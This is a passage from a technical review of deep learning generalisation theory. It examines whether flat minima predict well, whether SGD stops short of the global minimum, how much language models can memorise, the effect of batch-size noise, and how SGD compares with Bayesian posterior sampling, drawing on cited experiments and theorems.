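Each row is sharper than the one above it and predicts at least as well. The *Fisher–Rao norm*, another measure designed to be unaffected by the rescaling of layers, ranks the methods in the same order. Results for other architectures were broadly similar, with some exceptions. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made networks sharper and slightly less accurate. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, SAM on its own produced slightly flatter networks that were also more accurate.

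The networks in the table differ in training error because the plain ones classified every training image correctly, while those trained with augmentation did not. Curvature shrinks as a classifier becomes more confident in the right labels, so the plain networks may look flat largely because they fit their data closely. That could account for much of the hundredfold difference in the table. Augmentation also resembles adding data, and adding data narrowed the basins in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

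Mason-Williams and colleagues offer another explanation, that sharpness reflects how complicated the learned function has to be. They trained networks to separate points on two rings, one inside the other. Moving the rings closer together made the minima sharper, since the boundary had to be more precise, but every network still classified all the test points correctly. Sharpness also rose when they randomised some of the labels, and this time accuracy generally fell. So a sharp minimum can come from memorised noise or from a fine distinction that the task requires.

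They also compared runs that used the same training method. Among the plain networks, those at flatter minima tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, as in the 2018 experiment. Networks trained with both augmentation and SAM showed no such relationship. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. The 2018 correlation can therefore be real without implying that a method that finds wider basins will predict better.

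Testing whether width causes good predictions requires changing the width and nothing else. Opazo reports that intervening on a flatness measure could substantially and reversibly suppress generalisation in long training runs on CIFAR-10. But the usual measure, as we saw, depends on how the classifier is parameterised, so intervening on it does not isolate flatness.

### Flat solutions that predict badly

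A single counterexample is enough to show that flatness does not guarantee good predictions. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, constructed one in a *convex* problem, where the landscape is a single bowl, possibly with a flat bottom. Each example is a random list $z$ of zeros and ones, with $2^P$ entries for $P$ training examples. The model has one weight $w_i$ for each entry, plus an extra weight $w_0$, and its loss on an example is

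$$l(w) = \frac12\max\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_iw_i^2 + w_0^2}-\rho,\ 0\right)^2.$$

If $z_i = 0$, the loss on that example doesn't depend on $w_i$. The chance that a particular entry is zero in all $P$ examples is $2^{-P}$, but there are $2^P$ entries, so the chance that at least one is zero in all of them is about 63%. If we set the weight for such an entry to 1 and all others to 0, the training loss is zero, and stays zero if we move the weights by up to $\rho$ in any direction. But half of all new examples have a one in that position, and the loss on each is $\tfrac12(1-\rho)^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the average out-of-sample loss is about 0.20.

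If $w_0 = \rho$ and every other weight is zero, the loss is zero on every possible example, but any increase in $w_0$ raises it. This minimum is sharper than the other and predicts perfectly.

In related constructions, Schliserman and colleagues showed that methods designed to find flat minima can also fail. They proved that a version of SAM that always uses the worst point in its neighbourhood can reach a flat minimum that predicts badly, in a setting where ordinary gradient descent and SGD achieve the best possible rates. SAM itself sometimes ended at a sharp minimum.

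These are worst cases that need an enormous number of parameters. The first construction has about a million parameters with 20 examples and about $10^{150}$ with 500. The same landscape contains a minimum, with every weight equal to zero, that is both flat and accurate. The result rules out a general guarantee that flat minima predict well, but it does not show that they usually predict badly.

A less artificial failure occurs with the logistic loss, which is the standard choice for classifiers with two classes. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, considered a network with one input and one hidden layer, trained on $P$ evenly spaced points with arbitrary labels. They constructed weights that give every training label log-odds of $\gamma$ in its favour, and proved that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian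 is at most a constant times

$$(P^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

With 100 points, this expression is about 4.5 when $\gamma = 10$ and about 0.0004 when $\gamma = 20$. A network can therefore memorise completely random labels and still lie in an arbitrarily flat region, provided its predictions are confident enough. The cause is the same shrinking curvature, $p(1-p)$, that complicates the 2018 test. The curvature of squared error does not shrink as the fit improves, so in the corresponding regression problem any network that fits noisy labels exactly must lie in a sharp region.

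### Where flatness provably helps

Qiao and Wang also found conditions under which flatness does help. In their simulations, gradient descent with a fixed step size did not converge to the overconfident solutions, especially when there were many examples, and larger steps led to smoother functions. They also proved a bound on the out-of-sample error of flat solutions. In the range of inputs where the true label is uncertain, the excess error falls at least as fast as $P^{-2/5}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so 32 times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter. This rate is close to the best that any method can achieve for the functions they consider, and it does not depend on the number of hidden units. Flatness is not enough on its own, because the theorem covers only solutions whose out-of-sample error already approaches the lowest possible value as data accumulate, however slowly. It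 also assumes that the network's outputs stay bounded and that the network fits the training data in that range at least as well as the true function does.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, proved a more direct link between flatness and out-of-sample error for squared error. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU or similar units, the inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. There are as many examples as input dimensions, and at least as many hidden units as examples. With 100 examples, the network has at least $100\times101 = 10{,}100$ weights, so $\alpha$ is below 0.01. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

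Rescaling the layers changes the trace, which is an apparent obstacle to any such theorem. Vardhan and colleagues avoid it by considering only the flattest perfect fits, since rescaling can lower a bad solution's trace only to a certain minimum. They identify a natural class of solutions that fit perfectly but predict badly because the hidden units point in the wrong directions. For ReLU units, the trace at these solutions is at least about $\sqrt P$ times the smallest trace of any perfect fit, or roughly 100 times with $P = 10{,}000$ examples.

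They then prove that if a perfect fit has a trace within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its out-of-sample error falls towards zero as a power of $P$. This holds only if the labels have very little noise and come from a sum of functions, each depending on one direction, that the network can approximate well. The counterexample of Schliserman and colleagues does not apply because it needs an input coordinate that is zero in every training example, which has probability zero with Gaussian inputs.

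The theorem covers only solutions close to the flattest. It does not imply that the flatter of two other solutions will predict better, because rescaling can make a good solution sharper than a bad one.

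## Does SGD really stop short of the global minimum?

Zhang and colleagues (2018) start from the premise that SGD "typically cannot find the global minimum" of the training loss, and use wide basins to explain why this does no harm. The premise is usually false for networks with more parameters than examples. They concede in their introduction that heavily overparameterised models can easily fit every training example, and their classifier fitted all 500 of its training images.

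### Fitting every example

A short construction by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues shows that a network with one hidden layer of $P$ ReLU units and $2P+d$ weights can fit any outputs, including random ones, for $P$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. All the units share the same $d$ input weights, which turn each input into a single number, and each unit has its own threshold. If we sort the inputs by that number and place one threshold just below each, the first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. We can then set the $P$ output weights one at a time, each fitting one more input without changing the outputs for the earlier ones. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, or about two per image.

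In practice, SGD finds parameters that fit the training data, although the existence of such parameters doesn't guarantee that it will. The CIFAR-10 networks fitted random labels and also images of pure random noise. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about 1.28 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes, with training settings that had not been adjusted for the purpose.

A classifier that labels every training image correctly can usually still lower its log loss by scaling up its weights, which makes its predictions more confident. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so SGD always stops short of the global minimum in this sense, though the remaining gap can be tiny.

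Reaching the global minimum also need not harm generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall a 2015 observation that test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit all their training data. But if all the solutions fit perfectly, basin width can only distinguish between equally good fits. The trade-off central to the 2018 theory requires cases where SGD ends with a worse fit than it could have reached.

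### Ways of stopping short

A fixed learning rate is one reason SGD can stop short of the minimum, because gradient noise keeps the average loss above the bottom of the basin. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that networks able to fit all their data still converge at a fixed rate if it is low enough, but other networks never do. Practitioners usually lower the rate towards the end of training, which removes much of the shortfall. A high rate can still improve generalisation when SGD fits the data perfectly. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 ended with no training mistakes at both a large and a small learning rate. The large rate gave lower test error, so the benefit came from which perfect fit SGD reached.

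Weight decay and data augmentation cause larger shortfalls. The table shows the results when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the image network Inception V3 on ImageNet with different safeguards. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of units at each step.

| Safeguards | Training accuracy | Test accuracy after training | Best test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% | 63.16% |
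| Weight decay | 90.60% | 67.18% | 72.57% |
| Augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% | Not reported |
| All three | 92.18% | 77.84% | Not reported |

Every safeguard against overfitting worsened the fit to the training data but improved predictions on new data. Xiao found the same with a ResNet-50, where an L2 penalty lowered training accuracy on ImageNet from 85.6% to 80.7% and raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4%. Both networks have roughly 25 million parameters, so $\alpha$ is about 0.05.

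The shortfall does not itself improve test accuracy, though. The last two rows of the table have almost the same training accuracy, but their test accuracies differ by five points. On CIFAR-10, random cropping raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31% while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Augmentation works because it adds information that the labels alone do not contain, such as the fact that a cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In the free energy, weight decay resembles the prior term $h/\alpha$, which favours small weights, rather than the width term $s/\alpha$.

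Zhang and colleagues (2018) cite early stopping as a sign that deeper minima predict worse. In the table, stopping at the best moment would have gained about three points without safeguards and five with weight decay. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the stopping point was chosen using the test images. There was no such gain on CIFAR-10. In linear networks, early stopping helps because the directions that overfit most are the slowest to learn. But a network stopped partway through training is not at a minimum, since its gradient is not zero. The free energy doesn't describe such a network because it compares the bottoms of basins.

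The theory ought to work best when some labels are wrong. If 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels are replaced with random ones, a tenth of those will be right by chance, so 36% of all labels will be wrong. A network that predicted the true classes, with the right allowance for wrong labels, would have a training loss of about 1.44 nats, while one that memorised the labels would have a loss near zero. With $\alpha \approx 0.03$, the first network has the lower free energy if its entropy is higher by just 0.044, which means a basin about 4.5% wider in a typical direction. We do not know the entropies, so this does not prove that the first network is more probable under the posterior. But Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that SGD memorised the labels at every level of corruption, and that test error rose steadily towards the 90% of random guessing as corruption increased. The noise in SGD was not enough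 to stop it short of the global minimum, even though stopping short would have helped.

The remaining cause is limited computation. When a data set is very large, training ends when the compute budget runs out, while the loss is still falling. This is normal for large language models, and it's the clearest case of SGD (or one of its variants) stopping short of the global minimum.

### Language models and one-pass training

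A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its training loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, published the weights of two such models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so

$$\alpha = \frac{33\times10^{12}}{1.6\times10^{12}}\approx 21.$$

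The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives $\alpha \approx 113$. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so $\alpha \approx 42$ (Arcee AI, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Both, like V4-Pro, are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Dividing by the parameters in use (49 billion in V4-Pro) would give a much larger $\alpha$.

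These figures count every token as an example, but tokens aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens come from the same sentence, and popular passages recur across the web. If we counted each document as one example and assumed 1,000 tokens per document, $\alpha$ for V4-Pro would be only 0.02. That would be an undercount, because the model is trained to predict each token in a document. The effective number of examples lies somewhere in between.

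In one-pass training, each batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch also estimates the out-of-sample error. Xiao compared this with ordinary image training. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training and test curves separated partway through. For language models trained on web text, the training and test losses stayed nearly identical throughout, even with a model 500 times larger and 250,000 times more computation.

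Methods for closing the gap between training and held-out loss lose that purpose when there is no gap. Xiao trained four language models with 151 million parameters each. The plain one reached a loss of 2.980 on held-out text, and adding an L2 penalty gave 2.975. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a term to the loss, did better at 2.952, although there was no overfitting to reduce. The best learning rate was well below the highest stable one, unlike in the image experiments.

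### How much could such a model memorise?

Measuring how much information these models' parameters can hold gives a better idea of how far they are from fitting everything. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures this with random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A model that assigns probability $p$ to a token can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A random string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 needs $64\times11 = 704$ bits. If a trained model can encode that string in 104 bits, it has stored 600 bits about it.

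Morris and colleagues added up these savings over training sets of increasing size. For transformers with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, the total levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to another family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. All of these estimates come from models far smaller than DeepSeek's, so what follows is an extrapolation.

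At 3.6 bits per parameter, V4-Pro could hold 5.8 trillion bits, or 0.17 bits for each training token. Using all of that to memorise the training text would bring its average training loss only about 0.12 nats below what its patterns alone could achieve, and the figure for V4-Flash is 0.02 nats. Xiao's small models, by comparison, had losses of about 3 nats. So memorisation can open only a small average gap between training and out-of-sample error in these models, though the gap may be larger for passages that occur many times. No training method could come close to a perfect fit, and the global minimum of the training loss must be well above zero.

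The same calculation explains why image networks interpolate so easily. A random label from ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 contain 166,000 bits, or about 0.1 bits for each of the network's 1.65 million parameters. A million random ImageNet labels require about 0.5 bits per parameter. Both figures are below the lowest capacity estimate, although that estimate comes from transformers and may not apply exactly to image networks.

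Morris and colleagues also found that the test loss of their models on real text peaked when the information in the training set began to exceed the model's capacity. The corresponding peak in linear networks occurs when the number of examples equals the number of parameters.

### Does small-batch noise help in one pass?

Gradient noise need not fade in one-pass training, so the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues describe has plenty of time to work. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether the noise affects what the network learns.

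They trained each kind of network once on a stream of fresh data and once by repeating a smaller set.

| Network | One-pass data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNext-T, a newer image network | ImageNet, ten passes with random alterations | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens |

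With repeated data, Vyas and colleagues confirmed the usual pattern. Large-batch runs did better at first, then levelled off at a higher test loss than small-batch runs. With fresh data, the large-batch runs stayed ahead at every number of steps. The one remaining advantage of small batches was that each step needed less computation. On CIFAR-5m, larger batches did worse for the same number of images used.

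Vyas and colleagues tested whether large batches lead to a different and better part of the loss landscape than small ones. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the same curve as a run that had used 512 from the start, but at later steps. So the noise from small batches had slowed training without leading the network to a different part of the landscape.

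Vyas and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, predictions of 70% and 30% are 0.1 away from predictions of 60% and 40%. Shortly after the switch, the distance between the network and a large-batch network with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two large-batch networks with different starting weights. A network that stayed on small batches was further away. Vyas and colleagues call the common route the "golden path" of noiseless gradient descent.

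They support this with a theorem for a single quadratic bowl. Each step there is linear in the current position, so noise with zero average doesn't change the average path and only adds to the loss. But the 2018 argument relies on noise that differs by direction and on there being more than one basin. The theorem includes neither, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

The ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so even one pass through CIFAR-5m gives only $\alpha \approx 0.45$. The model was undersampled, yet small batches gave no advantage. This suggests that repeating examples matters more than the number of examples per parameter. The lack of a generalisation gap does not fully explain the result, because a little weight decay did lower the test loss in one-pass training on CIFAR-5m.

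Later work on larger models supports this. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the largest batch size that doesn't worsen the loss at each stage of training. From a saved checkpoint, they started several branches with different batch sizes, trained each on 2 billion more tokens and compared the losses. The largest harmless batch size began near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that doubled twice during training. It took 43% fewer steps than the original small-batch run and reached a slightly better loss. If small-batch noise had been leading to better solutions throughout training, removing much of it should have worsened the loss. But their schedule kept the batches small at the beginning, when the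 choice of basin may be settled, so the result doesn't rule out an early effect.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that language models reached a lower validation loss when the batch size adapted during training than when it was fixed, whether small or large. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) shows that training can be stable with a batch of a single sequence, but attributes the advantage of small batches to more progress per unit of computation while the model is far from convergence.

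### Equal loss, different abilities

These experiments compare models by their predictions on the kind of data they trained on. Two models whose predictions agree on that data can still differ in how useful they are for other purposes, and flatness may affect that usefulness in language models.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained transformers to fill in missing words in artificial text. They had generated the text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one data set. They trained one 235-million-parameter model normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it bad at later tasks. The losses were nearly equal, at 3.204 and 3.206. They then froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal activations to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

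| Model | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The exact probabilities have the lowest possible loss but were the least useful. On a third task, the normal model scored 55.7% with a Hessian trace of 8.0, and the sabotaged model scored 50.2% with a trace of 19.3. Larger models and models trained for longer after the loss had levelled off were also flatter and did better.

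Liu and colleagues proved that SGD should favour the flatter models. The next word is never certain, so the noise persists even at the global minimum. With a small learning rate, SGD then drifts along the set of minima towards a lower trace, as it did in the two-weight chain. They also used a toy language of matching brackets to show why the flattest solution is the useful one. That solution counts brackets with two hidden units, while a solution that memorises the answers needs many units whose outputs partly cancel, and this cancellation raises the trace.

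This is decent evidence that flatness can accompany useful internal features, but much weaker evidence about cause. Sabotaging a model changes more than its curvature, the trace depends on how the weights are scaled, and the theorem is about SGD while the experiments used a variant called AdamW. The evidence also supports a different claim from the 2018 paper's. These models had practically reached the global minimum, their training and out-of-sample losses were equal, and flatness separated solutions that were equally good at the original task. Real language models stop far above their lowest possible loss, so we can't assume the same drift matters for them.

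### Where the width term is large

The table compares the regimes. The width term in the free energy is $s/\alpha$, so $1/\alpha$ is the extra training loss that an entropy advantage of 1 can outweigh. This is an upper estimate, because flat directions should not count. The third column gives the information per parameter needed to memorise the answers. It assumes 4.3 bits per token for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (its loss on new text) and 2 bits per token for the DeepSeek models.

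| Training | $1/\alpha$ | Bits to memorise, per parameter | Lowest training error reached? | Does stopping short help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 aeroplane-or-car classifier | 2.6 | 0.4 | Yes | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 network without safeguards | 33 | 0.1 | Yes | It would if labels were wrong |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L2 penalty | 20 | 0.5 | No, because of the penalty | The penalty helps |
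| Language model with 1.5 billion parameters, many passes over 1 billion tokens | 1.5 | 3 | No, if stopped at the best point | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 40 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.009 | 225 | No | No |

The 2018 theory requires both a large width term and a missed global minimum. In the first two rows, the width term is large, but SGD still reaches the lowest training error. In the last two, training clearly misses it, but a basin 2.7 times as wide in every direction would justify at most 0.05 nats of extra loss. Image networks with safeguards combine a large width term with a missed minimum, but the safeguards cause the shortfall, not the noise in SGD.

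### Cases in between

The best candidate for the theory is a language model trained for many passes over a limited amount of text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. Batches of about 64 sequences gave the lowest validation losses, compared with the 512 to 2,048 used for similar models in one-pass training.

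| Parameters | $\alpha$ | Best loss, batches of 512 | Best loss, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 6.5 | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 2.1 | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.67 | 3.124 | 2.977 |

For the largest model, the big batches eventually reached a lower training loss than batches of 64, but their validation loss was worse and began to rise. The best stopping point was after 8 passes with batches of 512 and after 20 with batches of 64. So at around one token per parameter, a worse fit to the training data went with better predictions, and gradient noise probably contributed. But batches of 16 ended with lower training loss and higher validation loss than batches of 64, so more noise didn't always lead to a worse fit or a better model.

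Min did not measure basin width, and other changes could replace part of the benefit. Three changes together cut the gap between the two batch sizes from 0.147 to 0.084: regrouping the documents into new sequences on every pass, using one shared matrix for reading and predicting tokens, and applying weight decay to that matrix.

Other studies find that standard remedies for overfitting become useful again when training text is repeated. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that models with 300 million parameters overfit 200 million tokens ($\alpha \approx 0.67$) after too many passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay always raised the loss in a single pass but cut the penalty from overfitting by about 70% when the data repeated. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*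 (2026) found that augmenting scarce text during training lowered the validation loss and improved average accuracy on later tests.

Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model continues training on a small specialised data set, is even more undersampled. Often people train only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights fixed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits of storage per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 20 million bits. A data set of 5,000 answers, each 200 tokens long, contains about 2 million bits at 2 bits per token, so the adapter could hold ten times the information needed to memorise it.

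In this fine-tuning case, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a perfect fit is possible, but people often stop after a few passes through the data. The 2018 formula needs adjusting before it applies, because its prior pulls the weights towards zero and a sensible prior for fine-tuning would pull them towards the pretrained values. Stopping early keeps the weights close to those values whether or not the basin is wide, so an experiment would have to vary the distance from the pretrained weights and the basin width separately to tell which one matters.

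## Does SGD find the parameters that Bayesian inference favours?

SGD returns a single setting of the parameters, while Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting. Researchers have compared them by checking whether SGD produces each possible function with roughly its posterior probability, reaches the same out-of-sample error as Bayesian inference, and ends in the region of parameter space where the posterior is concentrated. Trained networks come close to the posterior in some of these tests, but in others most of the posterior probability lies on parameters that training does not reach in a reasonable time.

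### How often does SGD find each function?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared functions instead of weights in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. It has about 1.85 million parameters, so $\alpha \approx 0.005$. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images. A network that fits every training image could in principle label those test images in any of $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) ways.

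To measure what SGD tends to find, they trained a million networks from different random starting weights. They stopped each one as soon as it classified every training image correctly, then counted how often the networks produced each labelling of the test images.

The posterior probability of a labelling is its share of the random weight settings that fit the training images. Drawing random weights until some of them fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a *Gaussian process*. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many small contributions, so the outputs for any set of images follow a joint bell curve. The architecture determines the covariance $K$ of this curve, which is larger for images that the network treats as similar. If $X$ stands for the training images, $*$ for the test images, $y$ for the training labels (written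 as +1 and −1) and $\sigma^2$ for the assumed label noise, the posterior for the test outputs is also a bell curve, with

$$\text{mean} = K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{covariance} = K_{**}-K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{X*}.$$

Suppose there is one training image with label +1 and no label noise. The outputs for this image and a test image each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The test output then has mean 0.8 and variance $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$, so it is positive with a probability of about 91%. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of test outputs in this way, without using any weights, and turned each output into a label by its sign.

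The two methods mostly found the same labellings. Both found 913 labellings, which accounted for 99.96% of the Gaussian process posterior samples and 97.70% of the SGD runs. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the probabilities that the two methods gave each of these typically differed by less than a factor of ten. An average labelling has a posterior probability of about $10^{-30}$, so both methods concentrated on the same tiny fraction of possible labellings. The average test error was 1.61% for posterior samples and 1.88% for SGD.

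Mingard and colleagues concluded that the mapping from parameters to functions matters more than any special property of SGD. Only about 167,000 of the $10^{30}$ labellings contain three or fewer mistakes, but they have nearly all of the posterior probability because each one is so much more probable than a labelling with many mistakes. The most probable functions also tended to be simple, meaning that few test images lay close to the boundary between the two classes. On this account, a network generalises because most of the weight settings that fit the training data compute a good function, and SGD finds them roughly in proportion to their number.

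The agreement also held for Adam and other variants of SGD, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews. Adding a pooling layer, which summarises small patches of an image, made the labelling with the fewest errors more probable under both Adam and the posterior. Changing the batch size shifted the probabilities slightly, but adjusting the learning rate could compensate.

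The match is less surprising than the figure of $10^{30}$ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different test images were roughly independent, and that some images were much harder than others. If five images are ambiguous and the rest are easy, only $2^5 = 32$ labellings are likely, and five error rates determine their probabilities. So the agreement may mean little more than that each image is about equally hard for both methods.

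The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, which do not learn new features from the data. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of networks of ordinary width and found larger differences between SGD and the posterior. This fits the result that small trained networks predicted worse than typical parameter settings with the same training loss, while very wide ones did about as well.

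The experiment supports the part of the 2018 argument that relies on volume, since the posterior probability of a function is the prior-weighted volume of the parameters that compute it. It gives less support to the part that relies on gradient noise. Mingard and colleagues also tested the *neural tangent kernel*, which approximates training an infinitely wide network by gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the posterior and SGD. But it did not produce the labellings found in about a third of the SGD runs, so the finite steps and noise of SGD may affect which functions it finds, even if they barely change the average error. The starting weights may explain much of the agreement between SGD and the posterior, because they come from essentially the same distribution as the prior.

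### Networks for which we know the best possible error

Nobody knows the lowest error any method could reach on real images. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated it for a student network that learns from a random teacher network of the same shape. The student is given the architecture, the distribution of the teacher's weights and the amount of label noise, so the Bayesian average is optimal. In their calculation, the number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the number of examples in proportion to the number of weights. Most of their training experiments used between 5 and 10 examples per weight.

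The theory predicts two kinds of solution. In the *universal* solution, as Barbier and colleagues call it, the student matches the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without reproducing any of the teacher's hidden units. In the *specialised* solution, the student's hidden units align with the teacher's, and the student's error is lower. Above a critical number of examples, the specialised solution has almost all of the posterior probability.

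Training may not find the specialised solution. Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), a method that moves the weights like a rolling ball and would eventually visit every region in proportion to its posterior probability. When they started it near the teacher's weights, it stayed at the specialised solution. When they started it from random weights, with the teacher's output weights all equal, the error quickly fell to the universal level and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, if this time grew as $e^{0.05d}$ with $d$ inputs, going from 100 to 200 inputs would multiply it by about 150.

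Water can stay liquid below its freezing point in the same way, although ice has the lower free energy. Adam behaved like the sampler, reaching a plateau early and needing exponentially many steps to leave it.

The height of the plateau depends on how much averaging the predictor does. Given the data, the teacher and a posterior sample are two independent draws from the same distribution. For any new input, the teacher's output differs from the posterior average by some variance $v$, and the sample's output differs from it by another $v$, so the expected squared difference between teacher and sample is $2v$. Averaging $s$ samples reduces the sample's share to $v/s$, which gives a total of

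$$v + \frac{v}{s} = \frac{s+1}{s}\,v.$$

The table gives each error divided by the error of the full average at the universal solution. The networks use ReLU units, the teacher has 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, and there are 160,000 examples, or 8 per teacher weight.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Full average at the specialised solution (optimal) | Below 1 |
| Full average at the universal solution | 1 |
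| Average of five posterior samples | 1.2 |
| One posterior sample | 2 |
| Adam, student with 100 hidden units | About 2 |
| Adam, student with 500 hidden units | About 1.2 |

The last row qualifies an earlier point, that SGD cannot get the benefit of averaging because it returns only one parameter setting. Five networks with 100 hidden units each can be merged into one with 500, so a large network can hold an average of several small ones. Barbier and colleagues suggest that Adam effectively does this. But making the student larger lowered its error only towards 1, and the student still did not find the specialised solution.

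With tanh units, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, Adam's plateau was close to 1 even when the student was the same size as the teacher. The theory predicts that such a student can learn only a linear function until it specialises. As we saw, a well-tuned optimiser can match the Bayesian average for linear functions.

These results depend on the teacher. When its output weights differ, the hidden units with the largest output weights are easiest to learn, and specialisation proceeds in stages. When the output weights are normally distributed, the experiments showed no clear sign of an exponentially long wait. Earlier experiments by Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), reported in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, showed that Adam did better than the universal solution predicts for teachers of this kind when there were many examples.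 In the same paper, HMC reached the specialised solution from random weights for tanh networks with 150 inputs, while Adam's error was more than twice as high. So the better solution can sometimes be reached at moderate sizes.

The formulas come from the replica method, a physics technique that is not fully rigorous, but they match the simulations closely. The teachers are also random networks, and real tasks may have structure that makes good solutions easier to find. The main lesson for the 2018 argument is that a region can hold nearly all of the posterior and still be hard to reach. Gradient noise did not solve this problem in the experiments with Adam, but each batch contained a quarter of the data, so the noise was weak. HMC also got stuck, although it would sample the posterior correctly if it ran for long enough.

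### How fast the error falls with more data

A weaker test is whether the error of trained networks falls at the same rate as the Bayes-optimal error as the amount of data grows. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies teacher networks whose hidden units, or *features*, differ in importance. The output weight of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$ the tenth feature has a tenth of the first feature's weight.

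A feature with output weight $v_i$ can be learned only if

$$\frac{P}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold that depends on the type of hidden unit. Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $\Delta$ is the variance of the label noise and $\varepsilon$ is the Bayes-optimal error. The features that the student has not yet learned act as extra noise, which is why $\varepsilon$ appears in the denominator. As the data grow, the features cross the threshold one after another, and the error drops each time.

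The $k_c$ learnable features have $k_cd$ weights in total, and for $\beta > 1/2$ the Bayes-optimal error is proportional to $k_cd/P$. Similarly, in the earlier results the excess error depended on the number of directions that the data constrain, or on the learning coefficient, rather than on the total number of parameters. With $\beta = 1$, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnable features, so the error halves. Once the student has learned every feature, quadrupling the data cuts the error to a quarter.

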